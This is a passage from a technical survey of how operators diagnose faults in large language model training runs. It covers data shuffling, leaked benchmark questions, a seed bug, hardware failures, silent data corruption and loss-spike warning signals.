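The symbol ⊕ gives 1 wherever two binary strings differ. F is a scrambling function, and k is a key that changes in each round. The step is reversible even if F is not, because the old R becomes the new L, so anyone with the key can recompute F(R, k) and recover the old L. Two places in the reading order therefore never lead to the same block, and the program still needs no table.

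Places 6 and 7 are 0110 and 0111 in binary. If F turns 10 into 11 and 11 into 01, one round sends place 6 to place 10 (1010) and place 7 to place 12 (1100). Further rounds with other keys break up the remaining patterns.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the linear formula can produce at most N² orders of N blocks. For 1,000 blocks that is a million, out of more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders. They also tested the formula and their version of the Feistel network on lists of five items, which have 120 possible orders. The formula clearly failed to produce all 120 equally often, and the Feistel network needed about 20 rounds to do so. A training run needs less randomness than this, since it only has to spread similar text across many batches.

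Marin restarted from step 160,000 with the new shuffle. The jump did not return, and the validation losses were better on every kind of text. The team had also replaced some math data and later added educational Python code, so the shuffle may not fully explain the better validation losses. But it is the more likely reason the jump disappeared, because the math collection the team removed had supplied only about 1% of the text. The loss on that collection would have had to change by almost 1 to move the average by 0.01.

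A more direct test, which Marin does not report, would be to measure the loss of a checkpoint from before the jump on the batches that came just after it. If the loss was already at the new level, the text was responsible. Anyone with the formula's constants could also list those batches and read them, because the formula always gives the same order, but Marin does not report doing this either.

Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, found a related fault while launching SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a data loader that read consecutive sequences from the same document, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a batch. The training loss did give a clue here, because it was noisier than with the previous loader. The engineers recognized the pattern from a bug they had fixed years earlier and shuffled all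 the sequences in about an hour.

### Test questions in Marin's training data

The other fault in Marin's first cooldown appeared in a benchmark score. The model got 54.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. OLMo 2 32B, the weakest model in Marin's comparison, got 76.4%, although the two had nearly the same average over all the benchmarks. Marin's model did much better on GSM8K with a different prompt format, which led the team to investigate.

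The team found the GSM8K test questions in the training data. It had updated its preprocessing to drop the file that contained them, but the cluster still held an older, cached copy of the dataset.

Training on leaked test questions usually raises a model's score, but in Marin's case it lowered the GSM8K score, so an operator who checked only for suspiciously high scores would have missed the leak. Marin's explanation is that the leaked copies lacked the calculator notes, such as `<<16-7=9>>`, that appear in GSM8K's original solutions. The model had learned the version without notes so well that it assigned the notes very low probability, and it did badly on prompts that included them.

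It could not have shown up in the training loss either, because GSM8K's test questions, about 1,300 in total, would make up around a millionth of the 1.07 trillion tokens in the cooldown.

After the second cooldown, which used clean math data, the score rose to 69.1%. Better data probably accounts for some of this gain, because the score also rose from 10.4% to 15.3% on MATH, a harder set of problems that Marin had no reason to think had leaked. The team could separate the two effects by testing both versions of the model with and without the calculator notes. If the notes hurt only the first version, Marin's explanation is probably right.

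### SmolLM3's random seeds

Once Hugging Face had fixed its data loader, SmolLM3 trained smoothly for two days on 384 GPUs, with the loss falling and the benchmark scores rising. After about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the engineers compared those scores with the scores of saved checkpoints from SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM3 was larger and had better training data, but it scored worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point.

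The team compared the two models on benchmarks, which gave a common scale. Comparing their losses would have been less informative because the models split text into tokens differently, so a loss per token doesn't mean the same thing for both.

The engineers had already tested each change to the architecture and data in smaller experiments. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among several GPUs. SmolLM2 fit on one GPU, but each copy of SmolLM3 needed two. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with SmolLM3's recipe, with and without tensor parallelism. The run with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores.

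Hugging Face traced the difference to the random seed. Both GPUs in a pair used the same seed to draw their starting weights, so the two halves of a divided matrix began with the same numbers. To see why this matters, consider a feed-forward block split across two GPUs. The first GPU holds matrices A and C, the second holds A′ and C′, and the block's output is

C · f(A·x) + C′ · f(A′·x)

where f is the activation function. If A′ = A and C′ = C, the output is just 2C · f(A·x), and the second GPU contributes nothing new. Both halves also receive the same gradients. In exact arithmetic they would stay identical for the whole run, and the block would have half as many distinct units as its size suggests.

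Lasting duplication between the halves would fit what the team saw. The 3-billion-parameter model performed much like SmolLM2, which had little more than half as many parameters, and its scores levelled off at similar points. But Hugging Face says only that the starting weights were correlated, and rounding differences could have separated the halves during training.

The team fixed the bug by adding each GPU's number within its pair to the seed. The divided and undivided models then matched in loss and benchmark scores. The team also trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with SmolLM2's recipe and one with SmolLM3's. Both now beat the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, and SmolLM3's recipe did better.

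The engineers found the bug within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the run from the beginning. This discarded about 9% of the planned training, but they expected that continuing would produce a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

Few faults in public training records have such a well-established cause. The team reproduced the problem in a smaller model by changing one thing, found the line of code responsible, and showed that correcting it closed the gap.

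The earlier experiments at 3 billion parameters had also used tensor parallelism, and their results had seemed reasonable. They all had the same bug, so comparing them with one another could not expose it. SmolLM3's loss was higher than it should have been, but nobody could tell from the loss curve without a similar run that lacked the bug.

Hugging Face therefore advises teams to run benchmarks early and to ask other developers for intermediate checkpoints. In *SmolLM3*, the model's release post, the company promised to share its own checkpoints and training logs, which later teams could use in the same way.

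### IDEFICS-80B's two losses

Operators can also compare losses within a single run if the program logs the loss separately for each kind of data. Hugging Face did this in 2023 for IDEFICS-80B. The team froze an existing language model and an existing image model and trained about 14 billion new parameters to connect them.

*OBELICS* (2023), the paper on the model's training data, reports that web pages with text and images supplied about 80% of the tokens and single images with captions supplied the rest. The curves in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* show that the captions were much easier for the model to predict. Some loss spikes appeared in both datasets at once, and others in only one.

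A spike in both datasets suggests a problem in something they share, such as the model's weights or the optimizer's state. A spike in one suggests unusual material in that dataset. Neither inference is safe, for several reasons:

- **Bad data can spread its effects.** A bad batch of captions could damage the shared weights, and the loss on web pages would then rise too.
- **Damage to the model can be selective.** A fault in the weights may affect only certain inputs, like the "Commandery" example from Chen and colleagues.
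- **A short spike can miss a dataset.** Each IDEFICS-80B batch came from only one of the two sources. If one batch in five held captions, a spike lasting three steps had a 51% chance (0.8³) of containing no caption batch at all, and it would then seem to affect only the web pages.

For a stronger test, the team could run a small, fixed sample from each of the two datasets through checkpoints saved before and during a spike. Because the samples don't change, any rise in loss must come from the model.

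Logging only the sum of two losses can also hide problems. Sanh (2023), in *Training an open-access 80 billion parameters vision and language model*, reports that spikes in the training loss often coincided with sudden drops in the z-loss penalty. When the two are added, the drop cancels part of the spike.

The IDEFICS-80B team responded to serious spikes by returning to an earlier checkpoint, sometimes with a lower learning rate. According to *OBELICS*, the engineers also reshuffled the data. Sanh counts 11 rollbacks over 35,000 steps, while *OBELICS* reports three restarts. The two counts may cover different events. Neither source says that the team chose its response based on which dataset's loss had spiked.

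The team did use the separate losses to interpret a plateau. After about 15,000 steps, the overall training loss had almost stopped falling, and only the loss on captions was still improving. Sanh attributes the improvement on captions to the model adapting to their style rather than getting better at connecting images with words. Validation and benchmark results had also stalled, which supports his reading. The engineers tried unfreezing more of the model, but the loss rose and then settled at a higher level. Sanh doesn't say in his slides whether the separate losses prompted this attempt.

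### Decisions based on domain and validation results

IDEFICS-80B is the clearest public example of a run whose training loss was split by source. Operators have more often acted on validation losses and benchmark scores for particular kinds of text.

| Run | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | Validation loss on newer text and on text like the training data | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
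| Marin 32B | Validation loss that stayed level while training loss jumped | Replace the shuffle and repeat the cooldown |
| Marin 32B | GSM8K score under two prompt formats | Remove the leaked test questions |
| SmolLM2 | Math and code benchmark scores below target | Build new math and code datasets and add them during the run |
| SmolLM3 | Benchmark scores below those of an older, smaller model | Find the seed bug and restart |
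| IDEFICS-80B | Training loss for each of two datasets | None recorded |

Validation losses and benchmark scores are easier to act on than the training loss for a single source, because the test material stays the same. A source's training loss can change because the model has changed or because training has reached different text from that source.

Small sources also produce noisy loss curves. Marin 32B took 0.5% of its early training text from Proof-Pile 2, a collection of mathematical and scientific writing. That is about 41 of the 8,192 sequences in a batch. If loss varies as much among these sequences as it does across the full batch, the average loss on this source would be about 14 times as noisy as the overall loss. An operator would have to average it over about 200 steps to match the precision of the overall loss at a single step.

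Even so, losses by source could have helped Marin diagnose the problem with its shuffle. The program shuffled each dataset separately, so a jump caused by one badly ordered dataset should have appeared mainly in that dataset's loss, and the engineers would have known which dataset to check.

### Sudden falls in loss

A sudden fall in the training loss can also have more than one cause, although operators are less likely to suspect a fault. Bekman saw such a fall while measuring the speed of a training program by training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with only eight samples per step. After a long period of slow improvement, the loss dropped from 4 to 2.5 in about 60 steps, or 480 samples, which means the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 2% to 8%.

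Bekman's colleague Gautam Mittal called this "the grokking moment", and *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* presents it as a point where the model suddenly learned to generalize. *A Survey on Grokking*, by Bertolotti and Cazzola, gives the more usual meaning of grokking, a delay in which the training loss is already near zero but the model still does badly on test data. In Bekman's run, the training loss itself fell and was still far from zero afterwards.

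The model may well have learned something important in those 60 steps, but a run of easier text would also lower the training loss, and Bekman shows no validation loss. With eight samples per step, a few similar documents can noticeably change the curve. Measuring the loss on the same held-out text before and after the fall would distinguish the two explanations. Bekman adds that such dramatic improvements are unusual with much larger batches.

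None of the logbooks and accounts discussed here shows operators looking for learning stages, periods when a model acquires a particular ability. Sanh does divide the IDEFICS team's failed early experiments into three phases: a rapid fall in loss, a "honeymoon" of slow improvement, and then divergence. But these phases describe how training failed, and the team studied them to prevent the divergence.

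Operators have less reason to look for sudden drops in loss, since a lower loss seldom calls for a rollback. The K2 Team's automatic monitor, for example, responded only when the loss was too high. Such a monitor would miss a fault that makes the text easier to predict, like the extra escape characters that lowered OPT-175B's loss in its early runs.

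## Hardware failures and the signals used to find them

Operators deal more often with a training program that has stopped or slowed down than with faults such as bad shuffling or leaked test questions, which leave it running normally. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives three reasons to restart a training job: an error, an anomaly such as a loss spike that doesn't recover, or a stuck process. To catch errors and stuck processes, operators monitor whether the job is still running and how fast it is training.

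Large runs are fragile because all the GPUs must finish their share of a batch and combine their gradients before any can begin the next step. A single GPU therefore stops the run if it fails and delays thousands of others if it is slow.

### Restarts in OPT-175B and the BigScience runs

Zhang and colleagues report that OPT-175B had hardware failures as well as loss divergences. The hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed any that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 hosts (servers that each hold several GPUs). If each host held eight GPUs, as is usual, the run used only 124 hosts at a time.

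The team estimated another 70 or more automatic restarts by subtracting the manual restarts from the number of hosts replaced. This assumes that each restart removed one host, so the estimate is too high if engineers sometimes removed several suspect hosts at once. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts over 40 interruptions in one two-week period, including some not caused by hardware.

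BigScience trained its 13B model on a shared supercomputer, where each job could run for up to 20 hours before the team had to queue another. The engineers wrote a watchdog script that raised an alert if no job was running or scheduled. One night in August 2021, a job ended at 1:00 and the watchdog raised alerts at 1:49 and 2:49. By 3:56 a new job was in the queue, with an estimated wait of more than three days. The alerts went only to a log file at first, but the team later had them sent by email. The team also began to submit jobs in chains, so that the next job was already in the queue when the last one ended. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) recommends the same method.

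Automatic restarts can also repeat a failure. At iteration 43,680 of the 13B run, a GPU reported an uncorrectable memory error and the job crashed. Nobody was around to notice, and the scheduler started the next job on the same server, where it crashed during startup with a different message, "out of memory". Someone who saw only the second message might have thought the model was too big for the GPUs. The supercomputer's administrators confirmed that the server was faulty, and the next job ran normally on other machines. The error messages had not identified the server, so the engineers began to write a separate log for each server.

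The operators never explained an earlier crash, which came after more than ten hours of training. The error message suggested a lack of shared memory, but the servers they checked were using almost none of their 94 gigabytes. The next two 20-hour jobs ran without trouble.

One or two GPUs failed each week during BLOOM's training. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, a crash set training back about an hour and a half on average, because the program saved a checkpoint every three hours. The team kept 32 spare GPUs. They also needed a "kill switch", because the scheduler let only the person who had started a job stop it, and that person might be asleep when it hung. Liu and colleagues had hardware problems almost every week with the 480 GPUs that trained LLM360 K2, and kept four spare servers.

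### BLOOM's deadlock during evaluation

Hangs can be harder to diagnose than crashes because the program may print no error. In May 2022, BLOOM's training run repeatedly hung while measuring validation loss. Bekman, posting as stas00, described the diagnosis in a change to BigScience's code, *[valid] deadlock workaround* (2022). The engineers used the Python tool py-spy to take "stack dumps" of the stuck processes, showing which function each was in and which functions had called it. From these, Daniel Hesslow traced the hang to PyTorch's data loader, which fetches text for the model.

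The loader had a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. It appeared only sometimes because it depended on the timing of the processes, and PyTorch's developers had supposedly fixed it already. BigScience avoided it during validation by loading the text in the main process instead of in helper processes. Doing the same during training would have slowed it by 5 teraflops per GPU, about 3% of BLOOM's best speed, so the team kept the helpers there and accepted the risk of another hang.

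### Llama 3 405B's interruptions

Meta published a more systematic count for Llama 3 405B, which it trained on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades or changes to the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
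| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout of unknown cause | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
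| Seven other causes | 16 | 3.8% |

The shares here are calculated from the counts. Meta's table lists faulty GPUs at 30.1%, which doesn't match 148 out of 419. The same error probably explains why Meta lists all GPU problems at 58.7%, when the counts give 64%.

Software handled almost all of these interruptions, and only three needed major manual intervention. Meta saw few loss spikes and never had to correct for divergence. In this run, keeping the machines working took much more work than keeping the optimization stable.

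Throughput also varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Meta attributes this to midday heat, which affected how the GPUs adjusted their clock speeds. An operator comparing an afternoon with the previous night could mistake this variation for a new fault.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 0.3 interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day, compared with 0.5 for Llama 3 and an estimated 1.7 restarts for OPT-175B. The counts cover different kinds of failure, but they suggest that hardware and its management have improved.

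Larger clusters can cancel out that improvement. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stops the whole run for 10 minutes, the run trains for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. Their solution divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so the other groups can continue while one recovers. They estimate this raises training time to 80%.

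### How MegaScale located slow machines

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system ByteDance used to train models on more than 10,000 GPUs. Each server regularly sends a "heartbeat", a message with its status and recent logs. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, the system pauses the run, tests every server, replaces the faulty ones and reloads the last checkpoint.

The system also measures network traffic, which should follow the same pattern at every step. An unusual drop alerts an engineer, and a complete stop triggers automatic recovery. Heartbeats and network traffic count as watched signals because both have published alert rules. One production run restarted more than 100 times in several weeks, and the system found and fixed over 90% of the faults automatically.

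Slow machines were harder to find because they produced no errors. ByteDance's engineers noticed that identical jobs ran at different speeds, but tests of individual GPUs showed no clear differences. They then timed the main calculations on every GPU during real training and plotted the results as a heat map. About 0.5% of the machines were much slower than the rest. A job on ten machines had a 95% chance of avoiding them all, but a job on 1,250 would almost certainly include several. Some hosts took about 10% longer for the same calculation in every experiment, so the team concluded that the machines were at fault and removed them.

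Another slowdown had a software cause. Training steps gradually took longer, although the calculations and the network were as fast as before. The engineers inferred that some GPUs were starting the final exchange of gradients late. In a small test with two GPUs per group, first one lagged and then the other, by a growing margin, whereas a faulty machine would have lagged consistently. The team traced the delays to parts of the code, including irregular garbage collection (the automatic clearing of unused memory), and largely stopped the slowdown by changing that code.

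Meta's tool identifies a slow GPU as the one that spends the least time communicating. Suppose three GPUs need 10, 10 and 12 seconds for their calculations, and exchanging the results takes 1 second. The two faster GPUs each spend 3 seconds in communication, including 2 seconds waiting for the slow one, which spends only 1 second.

For hangs, the tool maps which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to its end. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. MegaScale uses a simpler method, in which engineers look for the GPU with no log entry, because GPUs that time out while waiting record what they were doing and a hung GPU records nothing.

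### Silent data corruption

Hardware can return a wrong number without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. The effect depends on which bit is wrong. In BF16, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.01 changes the value to about 3 × 10³⁶, while flipping the last mantissa bit changes it by less than 1%.

A very large hardware error can look like an optimization fault. When the GPUs average their gradients, the error enters the update for every copy of the model, and the operator may see only a NaN or a spike in the loss or gradient norm. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists NaNs and gradient anomalies among the symptoms. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance's system looks for hidden failures by checking for fivefold increases in the loss or gradient norm. This check detects a fault only after it has affected training.

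Small errors may never show up in these signals. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both, with software that made healthy servers agree exactly. Any difference therefore came from the hardware. They measured the error in the gradient as

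‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where g is the correct gradient and g′ is the one from the faulty server. The worst value for any server was 0.051, so the corruption changed the gradient norm by at most 5.1%. On an ordinary plot, that would disappear in the noise.

During pretraining, the loss on the faulty servers stayed close to the correct loss even as the parameters drifted from their correct values. In fine-tuning, some servers caused loss spikes, and a few of these ruined the model. The experiments used one server at a time. In a large run, averaging with thousands of healthy GPUs would dilute small errors, but an error of 10³⁶ would still be enormous.

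Large runs provide some estimates of how common the problem is:

- Google expected corruption to affect its largest Gemini model every week or two (*Gemini*, 2023).
- Llama 3's six cases work out at one every nine days.
- In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions, or 5.5%. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to just seven hosts.
- *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected corruption, and that 6% of these repeats revealed a real hardware error. That is about one step in 6,700.

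These figures include only the corruption that the teams detected. Most of the errors that Ma and colleagues measured were small, and errors of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How certain a hardware diagnosis is

Operators can replace a suspect machine without changing the model, the data or the training settings. BigScience's faulty server met both parts of the test for a structural anomaly because the next job on it also crashed, and the crashes stopped when a job ran elsewhere. The administrators could also test the server separately. Operators can't test a learning rate outside a training run, and each attempt to change one in a large model takes days of training. Bloomberg changed 11 things to get a stable run and never learned which of them mattered.

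Hardware diagnoses are less certain when the fault is intermittent. Three of the 15 faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied made no errors in one experiment, though all three made at least tiny ones in another. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that some defective GPUs fail only on particular inputs, so a standard test can miss them. Its system repeats parts of the training work on several GPUs, with new values as training progresses, and compares the results.

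Automatic detectors have limits too. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested one by corrupting calculations in two small models. The detector caught 71% of the errors in one model and 63% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. Because real corruption is rare, most alarms in practice could be false. At Gemini 2.5's rate of corruption, and assuming the detector caught about 70% of errors, it would raise roughly six false alarms for every correct one.

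Swapping a machine can also mislead operators who are trying to explain a loss spike. The swap usually comes with a restart from an earlier checkpoint, and K2-Horizon's reruns showed that a restart alone sometimes prevents a spike. The old machine may therefore have been healthy even if the spike disappears after the swap.

A better test is to rerun the same step deterministically on different hardware. If the results differ, a machine is at fault. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says that Meituan, the Chinese company that developed the model, made every operation deterministic. Meta built a similar test that runs the same short training job on many servers and flags any whose checkpoint differs.

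Meta still needed several hours to several days to investigate each numerical failure. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Its engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Engineers can rarely trace an optimization fault to a single place like this. In Gemini 2.5's run, about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks to debug the model, 18 times the share that Google repeated because of suspected corruption.

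## Do the watched signals give warning before a spike?

Early warning of a loss spike would let operators or the training program act before the spike damaged the model. Several teams saw other signals move before the loss did. Marin found that jumps in the update norm "always preceded" its loss spikes. Those spikes also tended to follow large gradient norms, but Marin didn't report which of the two signals moved first. Walsh and colleagues found that the larger spikes in OLMo's gradient norm often came before loss spikes. OPT-175B's team reported only that the loss, the loss scale and the activation norm went wrong together.

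The update norm rises before the loss partly because the program computes the update last in each step. An oversized update at step 1,000 can't affect the training loss until step 1,001, so if large updates cause spikes, the update norm has to jump first. The gradient norm and the loss at each step come from the same batch and parameters, so an unusual batch can raise both at once.

A warning a few steps before a spike leaves too little time for most human decisions. OPT-175B's plan allowed 33 days for about 143,000 steps, or about 20 seconds per step, so a ten-step warning would have given the engineers just over three minutes. A program can act on even a one-step warning, because it can shrink an update before applying it.

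### Warnings that come to nothing

Marin's finding concerns the share of loss spikes that followed a jump in the update norm. To decide whether to respond to a jump, an operator needs the share of jumps that were followed by a loss spike. The two can be very different. If a run had ten loss spikes, all preceded by jumps, but 1,000 jumps in total, 99% of the warnings would be false. Marin doesn't report how many jumps had no loss spike after them. In OLMo, gradient spikes were more frequent than loss spikes, so some must have been false warnings.

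Chronicles are a poor source for this second share, because engineers rarely write about a jump that had no consequences. Measuring it requires both signals at every step, including steps the team later discarded. The metric logs for OLMo 2, Marin and K2-Horizon are the best public candidates.

### Out-of-date averages in CLIP training

The clearest published counts come from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, trained such models with AdamW and tracked whether its running average of squared gradients, v, had fallen out of date. For each group of parameters they computed

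R = √(mean of g² / v)

where g is the current gradient. R is close to 1 when v is up to date. If a steady gradient of 1 jumps to 10 with β₂ = 0.99, v rises only to 1.99 and R is about 7.1. With β₂ = 0.95, v rises to 5.95 and R is about 4.1.

The researchers counted a jump when R reached 2.3 in the model's first layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors. They counted a loss spike when the loss repeatedly rose more than 3.2 standard deviations above its running average. Most loss spikes came one to eight steps after a jump:

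| Model | β₂ | Jumps in R | Loss spikes | Loss spikes that followed a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge | 0.99 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| ViT-Huge | 0.98 | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| ViT-Huge | 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-Huge | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-Large | 0.99 | 52 | 10 | 9 |
| ViT-Large | 0.98 | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| ViT-Large | 0.95 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| ViT-Large | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These counts add up to 27 of 30 loss spikes, although the paper's main text gives 28. But there were 173 jumps, so only 16% of them led to a loss spike. That is about 100 times the rate for an average stretch of eight steps, so R is informative, but most alarms based on it would have been false. R may do worse on other runs, because the researchers chose their thresholds by looking at these ones.

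The choice of layer mattered. When they measured R in a layer halfway through ViT-Huge, none of the 15 loss spikes followed a jump.

The remedy, StableAdamW, divides the learning rate for each group of parameters by R whenever R exceeds 1. If R jumps to 4, that group's step shrinks to a quarter of its size. False alarms do little harm because they only make some steps smaller. StableAdamW removed the spikes in ViT-Huge and gave better image-classification results than gradient clipping. Lowering β₂ also removed the spikes, but learning slowed if β₂ was too low.

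Marin's engineers knew of this work and hoped that clipping updates would help their 32B model, but the model kept spiking. Their rule compared the norm of the whole update with its recent values, so this result isn't a direct test of StableAdamW. Out-of-date averages may also matter less in language models that use β₂ = 0.95. At that setting, 25 jumps in the CLIP runs led to no loss spikes, but K2-Horizon's largest model had hundreds of them.

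One CLIP example helps show the order in which OPT-175B's three signals change. R jumped in the first layer, and then the loss, activations and gradients spiked together. The loss scale dropped several times because the gradients overflowed, so in this case it gave no advance warning of the instability. The researchers also note that the loss scale doesn't always drop during a loss spike and can drop for other reasons.

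### Tests on language models

The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm gave warning of spikes in its largest K2-Horizon model. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team modelled the chance of a spike beginning at each step, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how often it had been spiking. When the log gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase of pretraining and 1.8 times as high in the second. Higher norms 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect.

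Spikes are so rare that they remain unlikely at any given step even after those multipliers are applied. In the first phase, there were 83 spikes in the 210,000 steps that led to the final model, or about one in 2,500. If the gradient norm stays three standard deviations above normal for ten steps, the odds of a spike at the next step rise by a factor of 1.9³, or about seven, to roughly one in 370. The team also warns that a rise so close to the spike may be part of the spike itself.

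Slow growth in the gradient norm is an unreliable warning too. In OLMo-0424, spikes became more frequent as the norm grew. In *K2-V2*, the norm drifted upwards until about halfway through training, but loss spikes were most frequent in the first 20% of the run.

A fall in the gradients can also come before a spike, as *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) explains. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature λ, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. Adam divides the gradient by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients, and this in effect divides the curvature by √v. When gradients become very small, each step multiplies v by about β₂. With β₂ = 0.999, v falls to a quarter in about 1,400 steps, which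 doubles the effective curvature even if the valley hasn't changed.

The paper tests this on a transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on synthetic reasoning problems. Before each of seven loss spikes, v shrank at almost exactly the predicted rate in the embedding and parts of the attention layers. A predictor based on curvature in the gradient direction matched all seven spikes when it stayed above the limit for a sustained period. A 187-million-parameter language model also had spikes, and gradients in some layers shrank before one of them. An alarm for unusually large gradients would miss this shrinking. Curvature is more promising, but the evidence for it comes from only seven spikes in one small model, and training programs don't normally log it.

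The effect of β₂ on spike frequency is less clear. Lowering β₂ reduced spikes in this study and in the CLIP runs, but Liu (2026), in *Optimization 4*, found that a higher β₂ made them less frequent in a toy model. A higher β₂ makes v shrink more slowly, but it also makes v recover more slowly once gradients grow, so the net effect could depend on the model.

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tested warnings on runs they hadn't used to set the thresholds. They trained small transformers on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after a division). One rule measured the "roughness" of the last 500 losses:

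roughness = (standard deviation of step-to-step changes in log loss) / (standard deviation of log loss)

Independent noise gives a value of about 1.4 and a smooth drift gives a value near 0, so a low value triggered a warning. This rule caught all 23 spikes up to 500 steps ahead, and a more complex rule based on the geometry of the loss curve caught 22. Each rule gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. At that rate, K2-Horizon's largest model would have had about 110 over its 450,000 steps. The warnings could come much earlier than those in the CLIP runs, but a language model's loss also varies with the text in each batch, which could hide a smooth drift.

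### Thresholds and false alarms

An alarm's false-alarm rate depends on its threshold and on how the signal normally varies. Marin's update clipping acted on any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. With normally distributed noise and no real anomalies, a signal would exceed that limit in about 2.3% of steps, or about 1,800 of the 80,000 steps before the team added QK-Norm. That rate does little harm when each update is only shrunk slightly, but it would produce too many alerts for a team to investigate.

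A higher threshold helps much less when the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. The table compares the expected false alarms in 80,000 steps for normal noise and for one heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) with the same standard deviation:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Normal noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
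|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,820 | 1,620 |
| 3 | 108 | 554 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 130 |
| 6 | 0.00008 | 76 |

The heavy-tailed noise causes slightly fewer alarms than normally distributed noise when the threshold is two standard deviations, but far more when it is six. An operator who set a threshold by assuming a normal distribution could therefore mistake extreme but ordinary noise for faults.

A moving baseline changes the rate again, because a running average lags behind the signal. If the signal rises by one standard deviation over a 128-step window, with normally distributed noise, a two-standard-deviation rule flags about 5.7% of steps for as long as the rise continues. If the signal falls equally fast, the rule flags only 0.5% and is more likely to miss a real spike.

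Fixed thresholds have a similar problem. Besides its rollback rule, the K2 Team had an alert that fired after five consecutive losses above 0.95, if at least one was above 0.99. The loss averaged 0.88 near the end of the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest run, but 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second phase, which used different text. Without new thresholds, the alert would have fired almost continuously.

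AI2's training library has a stability monitor that adjusts to the recent level of each signal. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor* shows how it works:

1. Compare the current loss and gradient norm with their last 128 values.
2. Mark the step as a spike if either exceeds its average by more than six standard deviations.
3. Add the new values to the history, even if they are outliers.
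4. Record the share of marked steps over the whole run and over the last 10,000 steps.

The monitor doesn't stop the run or alert anyone. It also undercounts long spikes because of the third step. If the loss jumps to a high level and stays there, the first four high values raise the average and standard deviation so much that the monitor doesn't mark the fifth. A 100-step spike can therefore add no more to the loss count than a four-step one, although long spikes did more damage in the K2 models. *Every FLOP Counts* also reports that wide spikes in Ling sometimes pushed benchmark results close to random guessing.

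The spike score in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* is defined differently, as the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations above or below the average of the last 1,000. A score of 0.40 means 40 such values in 10,000 steps. Walsh and colleagues calculated it for one signal at a time, whereas the monitor in OLMo-core combines two, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Both are more useful for comparing recipes than for warning of the next spike.

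The K2 Team's method of counting spikes is less sensitive to outliers. It computes

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

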